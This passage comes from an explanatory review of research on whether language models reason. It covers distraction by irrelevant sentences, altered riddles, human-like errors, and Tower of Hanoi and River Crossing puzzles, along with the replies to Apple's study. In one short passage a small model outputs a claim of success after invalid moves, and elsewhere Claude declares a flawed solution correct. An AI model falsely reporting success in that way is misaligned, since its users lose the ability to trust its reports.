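An irrelevant sentence can disrupt a model's reasoning even if the model never uses the number in it. In another problem, Maria's $8 bar of soap lasts two months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence says that her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With one prompt, Codex used the 10 and answered $960. With another, it repeated the added sentence in its working but didn't use the 10, and answered $96, as if Maria needed a new bar every month.

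When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 Codex solutions to each of these problems, at least one was right 99.7 percent of the time, and the most common answer was right 88.1 percent of the time. The added sentences made correct reasoning less likely but did not remove the ability. Even so, when Codex answered once for each added sentence, it got every version right for only 6 of the 100 problems. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised this to 30.

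An instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy from 72.4 to 77.8 percent, and a solved example that contained an irrelevant sentence raised it to 76.8 percent. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) uses a stronger prompt, which directs a model to attend only to the relevant text. Ivanova and colleagues suggest trying a warning on GSM-NoOp. An improvement would be hard to interpret, because a warning could correct a model's misjudgment of what the questioner wants, but it would also reveal that the problem may contain irrelevant information.

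Training may be a better remedy. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from graphs of the required steps and added controlled distractions. The distractions affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Models trained on problems with strong distractions did better, even on problems unlike those in training. This fits the guess by Mirzadeh and colleagues that ordinary training problems contain too little irrelevant information, but it fits less well with their view that fine-tuning can't easily fix the weakness.

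### Riddles without the trick

Irrelevant information also misleads people. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies, the oldest from 1979, in which such information made children and even some adults worse at solving problems. If people and models make the same mistakes, it is harder to argue that the mistakes show an inability to reason.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, found that people and models make opposite mistakes. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, the day after Sunday, so there is no puzzle to solve.

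Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question ten times. A hundred people recruited at Princeton University answered six questions each, three of either kind:

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did significantly worse on the altered riddles. In 90.8 percent of their errors on these riddles, they gave an inventive answer where a literal one was enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal reading when it should have, but every other model treated more than a third of the altered riddles as trick questions.

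The researchers also tested whether the models had memorized the riddles by showing them the first 40 percent of each and asking for the rest. Models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. If the riddles differed only in difficulty, models should have done worse on both versions of the harder ones. This is some of the most direct evidence that familiarity with a problem can cause a model to fail on a changed version of it.

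Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that it is rational for the models to treat these questions as riddles, since most texts that look like riddles are riddles. They answer that the models are still responding to how the question looks instead of what it says. That seems right for the cowboy question, because one word makes the trick unnecessary. It is less clear for altered riddles such as "What do you call a fly with wings?", which make little sense as sincere questions. The researchers did accept unexpected answers that solved a problem in a logically valid way.

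The comparison with people has other weaknesses. Each person saw both kinds of question and could learn that some had no trick, while the models saw every question in isolation. People had unlimited time and paper, while the models had to answer without extended reasoning and explain themselves in one sentence. A model that reasoned at length might notice that the cowboy leaves a day later. The models' higher score on the original riddles is also weak evidence about reasoning, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle but could not do the same for the models.

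### Mistakes that people share

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found much more similarity between people and models. They gave 142 people and 46 models short descriptions of everyday events with a blank and two ways to fill it. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the solver has to say whether the painting is now north or south of him. The answer is north, because turning around doesn't move the painting.

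People chose the right word 71 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. They did better when the thing to the north was a distant city than when it was a painting, although the geometry is the same. Models showed the same pattern. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, made the errors most similar to people's. Its results across question types had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match.

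Carelessness doesn't explain people's errors. Studdiford and Lupyan asked another 70 people some questions twice in the same session. People who got a question wrong the first time had 3.84 times the odds of getting it wrong the second time, and some defended their wrong answers.

One set of questions closely resembles GSM-NoOp. In one version, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people choose whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The stove is irrelevant because the coffee isn't on it, and 79 percent of people correctly chose "colder." When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1 percent chose "colder." Most people probably assumed that Ali had turned on the stove to heat the stew. They used a detail because it seemed to be there for a reason, as a model may have done with the small kiwis. In both cases, it is debatable whether the answer was wrong.

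Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause inside the models. They identified attention heads that responded to the objects in a question, such as paintings and mountains, and others that responded to relations, such as north and south. Switching off the object heads made Gemma-4-12B's answers much less like people's. Switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. Results were similar across 15 models. The researchers conclude that these models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people probably do much of their everyday reasoning the same way.

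The evidence about people is indirect, because two systems can make the same errors for different reasons, and the researchers could not switch off parts of a human brain. Gemma-4-12B was also a weak solver, answering 61 percent of the problems correctly. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 percent, well above people, and their errors were less like people's, so the findings about attention heads may not apply to them.

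### What shared errors change

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude from errors on GSM-NoOp that models are incapable of genuine reasoning. People make similar errors, which weakens this inference, though not every inference from these failures. People who think that stew on a table gets warmer can still work out the right answer when someone points out where the stew is. Studdiford and Lupyan make the same point about the painting. Such an error is therefore poor evidence that a person lacks an ability, and it isn't good evidence that a model lacks one unless there is some further reason to treat the two differently.

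The narrower conclusion is that the solver, whether a person or a model, did not apply a general procedure to that particular problem. If the answer depends on whether the pot contains coffee or stew, something other than the rule about stoves and tables determined it. Studdiford and Lupyan accept this conclusion for both people and models, and reject the assumption that human reasoning is free of pattern matching.

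Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, and they expect someone who truly understands a question to answer it correctly every time. By that standard, people often don't reason about everyday events. A standard for "genuine reasoning" that people can meet would have to allow for occasional distraction and test whether the solver can find and correct the mistake. O1-preview's 77 percent on GSM-NoOp came from single attempts with no chance to reconsider after a challenge, so we can't tell from it whether the model would meet that standard.

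These studies also don't show that people would make the models' errors on GSM-NoOp. An everyday scene leaves details for the reader to fill in, while a school problem requires a calculation. People also avoided most of the errors that models made on the altered riddles. Until someone tests people on the kiwi problem and others like it, we can't say whether subtracting the small kiwis is a mistake people also make or one peculiar to language models.

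## Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles given to reasoning models

Most grade-school problems take fewer than ten steps, so they can't show how well a reasoning model handles a solution hundreds of moves long. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with four puzzles that can be made any size. Four of the six researchers, all at Apple, had also worked on GSM-Symbolic.

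"The Illusion of Thinking" used puzzles because math tests had given an unclear result. On MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, the reasoning versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek did about as well as the ordinary versions when both could write the same number of tokens. The reasoning versions did better on a 2024 competition exam, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exam. Reasoning may help more on harder problems, or fewer of the newer questions may have leaked into the training data. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam wasn't harder.

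### The four puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

Before the largest of *N* disks can move to the third peg, the other *N* − 1 must all be on the middle one. The solver then moves the largest disk and brings the others over on top of it. If M(*N*) is the smallest possible number of moves,

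M(*N*) = 2M(*N* − 1) + 1.

The shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. That is 7 moves for three disks, 1,023 for ten, and 1,048,575 for twenty.

The other three puzzles grow more slowly:

- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap between them, and have to change sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other color. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
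- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each could write up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at every puzzle size. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. A program checked every move and accepted solutions that were longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

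### Where the models failed

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds scored zero or close to it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

The first wrong move usually came long before the end:

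| Puzzle | Moves needed | Typical first wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 40 to 50 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | about 100 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 12 disks | 4,095 | before 50 |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | 4 |

Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got larger, but wrote less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although most were far below their token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues take it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how well reasoning scales with difficulty.

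They also extracted every candidate solution from Claude's written reasoning. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right answer early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles it found the right answer late, and with eight or more disks it hardly ever found it. In one transcript, Claude solved a two-disk puzzle and then went over the same three moves six more times. This is a poor example of wasted effort, because Claude twice remarked that the goal description seemed to be missing a disk, so the prompt may have been garbled.

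### Supplying the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues then added pseudocode for solving the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt. Accuracy hardly changed and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They find this surprising because following a method should take less work than discovering one.

The models' failure to improve when given the Tower of Hanoi algorithm would be less surprising if they already knew it, and it is in many programming textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues considered this objection and repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, with the same result. But their pseudocode for Checker Jumping describes a search that tries one move after another and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution. Of the two results, only the one for Tower of Hanoi is therefore evidence that models fail to carry out prescribed steps, although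 that pseudocode is recursive and requires the model to keep track of many unfinished subtasks at once.

### A comment written mostly by Claude

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. It attributes the collapse more to the design of the tests than to the models' reasoning. The first version listed Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, as an author ahead of Lawsen. Lawsen says that Claude did most of the writing and deserved first place, but that he removed its name because the preprint server's rules didn't allow it to be listed. He ran the experiments himself and noticed the comment's most important point, which concerns River Crossing.

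Apple's researchers used a three-seat boat for all the larger River Crossing puzzles. With three seats, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so they counted models as failing at something impossible. They have since dropped those sizes. In their reply, they say only that the puzzle changes character at six pairs, where a four-seat boat is best, but they add that accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, a solvable size. Lawsen also claims that models lost marks for correctly recognizing impossible puzzles, but he gives no example of a model doing so.

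His argument about output limits is weaker. The first version assumed that a model had to rewrite its whole list of moves after every move. The text would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and a 64,000-token limit would stop a model at six or seven disks, close to where the collapse occurred. Readers pointed out that models don't write this way. The first version also gave 5 tokens per move in the text while using 10 in its formulas.

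The revised version assumes a single list of moves at 10 tokens each. Eight disks then need about 2,600 tokens, twelve about 41,000 and thirteen about 82,000, so the token limit matters only from thirteen disks on. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came much earlier and argues that the models chose to stop. He cites a transcript posted on Twitter in which a model broke off "to avoid making this too long." Some attempts may have ended that way, but Shojaee and colleagues answer that failures typically began with a wrong move in the first 10 to 20 percent of the solution, which a decision to stop early doesn't explain. They also removed all puzzles with more than twelve disks, where the limit could have been a factor.

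The revised comment still contains mistakes. Its reference list gives the Apple paper the identifier of the DeepSeek-R1 paper. One table lists the Tower of Hanoi's branching factor (the number of options at each point) as 1, although nearly every position allows three legal moves. These mistakes don't affect the objection to River Crossing, which is correct.

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but he ran only a few trials and gives no percentages.

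### Would small slips be enough?

If a model gets each move right with probability 99.9 percent, and mistakes are independent, it has a 36 percent chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten disks. Adding one disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which squares the chance of success. A model that solves half its puzzles at one size would solve about 25 percent at the next size, then 6 percent, then less than half a percent. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move hasn't changed.

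DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to 99.33 percent accuracy per move. The last column shows what that rate predicts at other sizes:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.1% |

With a small, constant error rate, R1 should solve the nine-disk puzzle less than once in 25 attempts. Its measured accuracy there was close to zero, so its collapse is roughly what that error rate would produce.

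Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are harder to explain by a constant error rate per move. The model was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 95 percent accuracy, a constant error rate would give about 66 percent with eight disks, but Claude's accuracy was close to zero. Its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

If a model slips at a constant rate per move, its first mistake should come after about the same number of moves however many disks there are. At a 1 percent error rate, it would come at move 100 on average, so a first mistake a tenth of the way through a ten-disk puzzle is what we would expect from slips. Shojaee and colleagues stress that Claude failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten, which doesn't fit one consistent method. At the same error rate, chance alone would put the first mistake before move 50 in about 39 percent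 of attempts, but it would be less likely to bring the average of 25 attempts below 50.

They also argue that slips don't explain the failures, citing a run in which R1 always chose the most probable token. R1 did slightly worse than before, failing completely at eight disks. The run rules out random sampling as the cause, but a model's most probable next move can also be wrong.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) varies the number of moves while keeping the number of disks at ten. It asks for only the first *c* moves and shuffles the disks' labels so that a model can't recite a memorized list. As *c* grew, accuracy collapsed in the same way, and the curve matched a formula for accumulating random errors. The study concludes that reasoning did not fail. The matching curve can't rule out every other cause, but the result shows that length alone is enough to cause the collapse. *Empirical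 Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses nine puzzles and models up to GPT-5 Pro, adds disks in the usual way. It notes that each added disk doubles the length of the solution and lets local errors compound, so tests of this kind can't easily distinguish a limit on reasoning from accumulated small errors.

*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript in which Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended reasoning, made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk puzzle and then placed disk 5 on the smaller disk 3. In the shortest solution, every odd-numbered move moves the smallest disk, so move 23 broke a pattern that the model had followed from the start. The model continued to produce invalid moves and output a claim of success at move 63, which is the length of the shortest solution for six disks, not seven.

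### Planning and execution

Sinha and colleagues, who found that models failed a running-total task even when given the plan, distinguish *planning* (deciding which steps to take) from *execution* (carrying them out). They argue that the models in Apple's study must have had the right plan, because they followed it for many moves, and that the eventual failures were in execution.

A correct start on a large puzzle is weaker evidence of a general procedure than it seems. The shortest solutions for eight and ten disks both begin with the 63-move solution for six. A model that had memorized the six-disk solution could therefore make the first 63 moves of either puzzle correctly without being able to continue. The shuffled labels in the 2026 experiment make simple recall less likely, but they don't show that every model that starts well has a general procedure.

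Models released within a few months of each other also differed widely on the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues measured how many values each model could look up and add in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apple's experiments used models from early 2025 or before, so their collapse at eight disks is weak evidence of where a later model would fail. The comparison is rough, however, because a model can add numbers in any order, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, while disks have to move in sequence.

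Self-conditioning on earlier mistakes can't explain the scores in Apple's study, since the first wrong move already counts as failure. It matters in longer tasks that allow mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns from the prompt reduced the effect.

More recent work also reports long chains of dependent steps without collapse. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) has a model compute MD5, a standard checksum, through tool calls that depend on earlier results. The transcript runs to 196 steps, and a single wrong bit would ruin the checksum. The study presents its result as a counterexample to pessimism about compounding errors. When the model did the arithmetic itself, the method needed a vote among repeated answers to make each operation reliable.

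### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on a much larger scale to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model without reasoning training, and called it separately for every one of the 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the current position, the previous move and this rule:

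1. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
2. Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next call. For every move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of *k* with probability

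*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* at 99.9 percent and a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the whole million-move puzzle comes out right about 99.9 percent of the time. Without voting, that chance would be practically zero.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which wasn't quite true. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of votes because the model kept reading one peg's list from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Very long or badly formatted answers were also more likely to be wrong. Answers beyond about 700 tokens had an error rate near 10 percent, compared with roughly 0.1 percent for shorter ones, so the system discarded any answer over 750 tokens.

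In tests before the full run, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew, so a single move in a 20-disk puzzle is no harder for these models than one in a small puzzle when they are given the position and the rule. At 1 error in 1,000 moves, even a system without voting would complete an eight-disk puzzle 77 percent of the time, far more often than R1 did in one long answer.

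However, the surrounding program did much of what Apple's test demands of the model by supplying the rule, storing the position and starting every move with a clean prompt. Meyerson and colleagues say they meant to isolate execution, and leave open what the earlier collapse implies about reasoning. In a preliminary experiment, they left copies of the same model to work out how to divide a multiplication into parts. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with five-digit factors and about 95 percent of those with six-digit factors.

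*LEAD* (2026) compares similar single-move calls with longer runs on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The prompt gives the model the best strategy, and the model has to write the new position after each move. The written positions show whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one and recorded its result incorrectly, which a list of moves alone would not show.

### Shorter requests and solvable crossings

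Breaking a puzzle into pieces doesn't always help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks on, which should not have happened if the length of the answer had been the problem. As in Apple's experiments, it wrote more per request as the puzzle grew and then less near the point of failure. An approaching output limit is unlikely to explain the drop, since no request called for a long answer.

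The million-move result may differ because that study used the clockwise rule, which requires only the position and the previous move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used Apple's prompts with small changes. A solver who knows only the recursive method and starts in the middle of a puzzle has to work out which subtask is under way. The studies also differed in voting and choice of model, so comparing them can't show whether the rule explains the difference.

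In a second version, two copies of Gemini took turns. They did worse, and began to struggle at four disks. In most attempts they made only legal moves but shuffled disks back and forth without finishing, which looks more like a failure of planning than of execution.

River Crossing gave the opposite result. Once the researchers left out the impossible puzzles, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which took up to 200 moves. This solution needs less planning than its length suggests, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, keeping every actor with their agent. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs but a three-seat boat, so few sequences of moves work. Difficulty depends more on how tightly the rules restrict the moves than on the length of the solution.

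River Crossing also produced the failures in Apple's study that are hardest to explain as slips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the five-disk Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by about move 4 of an 11-move crossing with three pairs. In a transcript with two pairs, it rejected safe moves because it didn't notice that an actor's own agent was still on the same bank. It then overlooked a real violation in its third move and declared its solution correct. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web. That would fit the pattern-matching hypothesis, but a short crossing can also be hard because each move requires a search, while the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule. Gemini had little trouble with two-seat boats, which Apple used for two and three pairs, so not all reasoning models of that year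 shared the weakness.

### Stating a procedure, programming it and carrying it out

A model can succeed at the Tower of Hanoi by stating the method, writing a program that applies it, or listing the moves itself. The collapse in accuracy that Apple reported was in listing the moves. That result can't show that the models didn't know the method, and the test with added pseudocode suggests that they didn't fail for lack of knowledge.

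Lawsen's programs don't show much understanding either. The standard solution is a few lines long, and a model could reproduce it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues make this point when they explain why they didn't let their models write code, which they compare to using software in an exam on integration. A better test would use a modified puzzle with no published program, so that the model would have to adapt the method before writing it down.

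Listing the moves fairly tests whether a model can carry out a procedure, but it also tests memory. A person moving real disks can see the current position by looking at the pegs. The models in Apple's study had to return a bare list of moves, so unless they also wrote down the position as they went, they had to reconstruct it from the moves already listed. The 20-disk system received the current position before every move.
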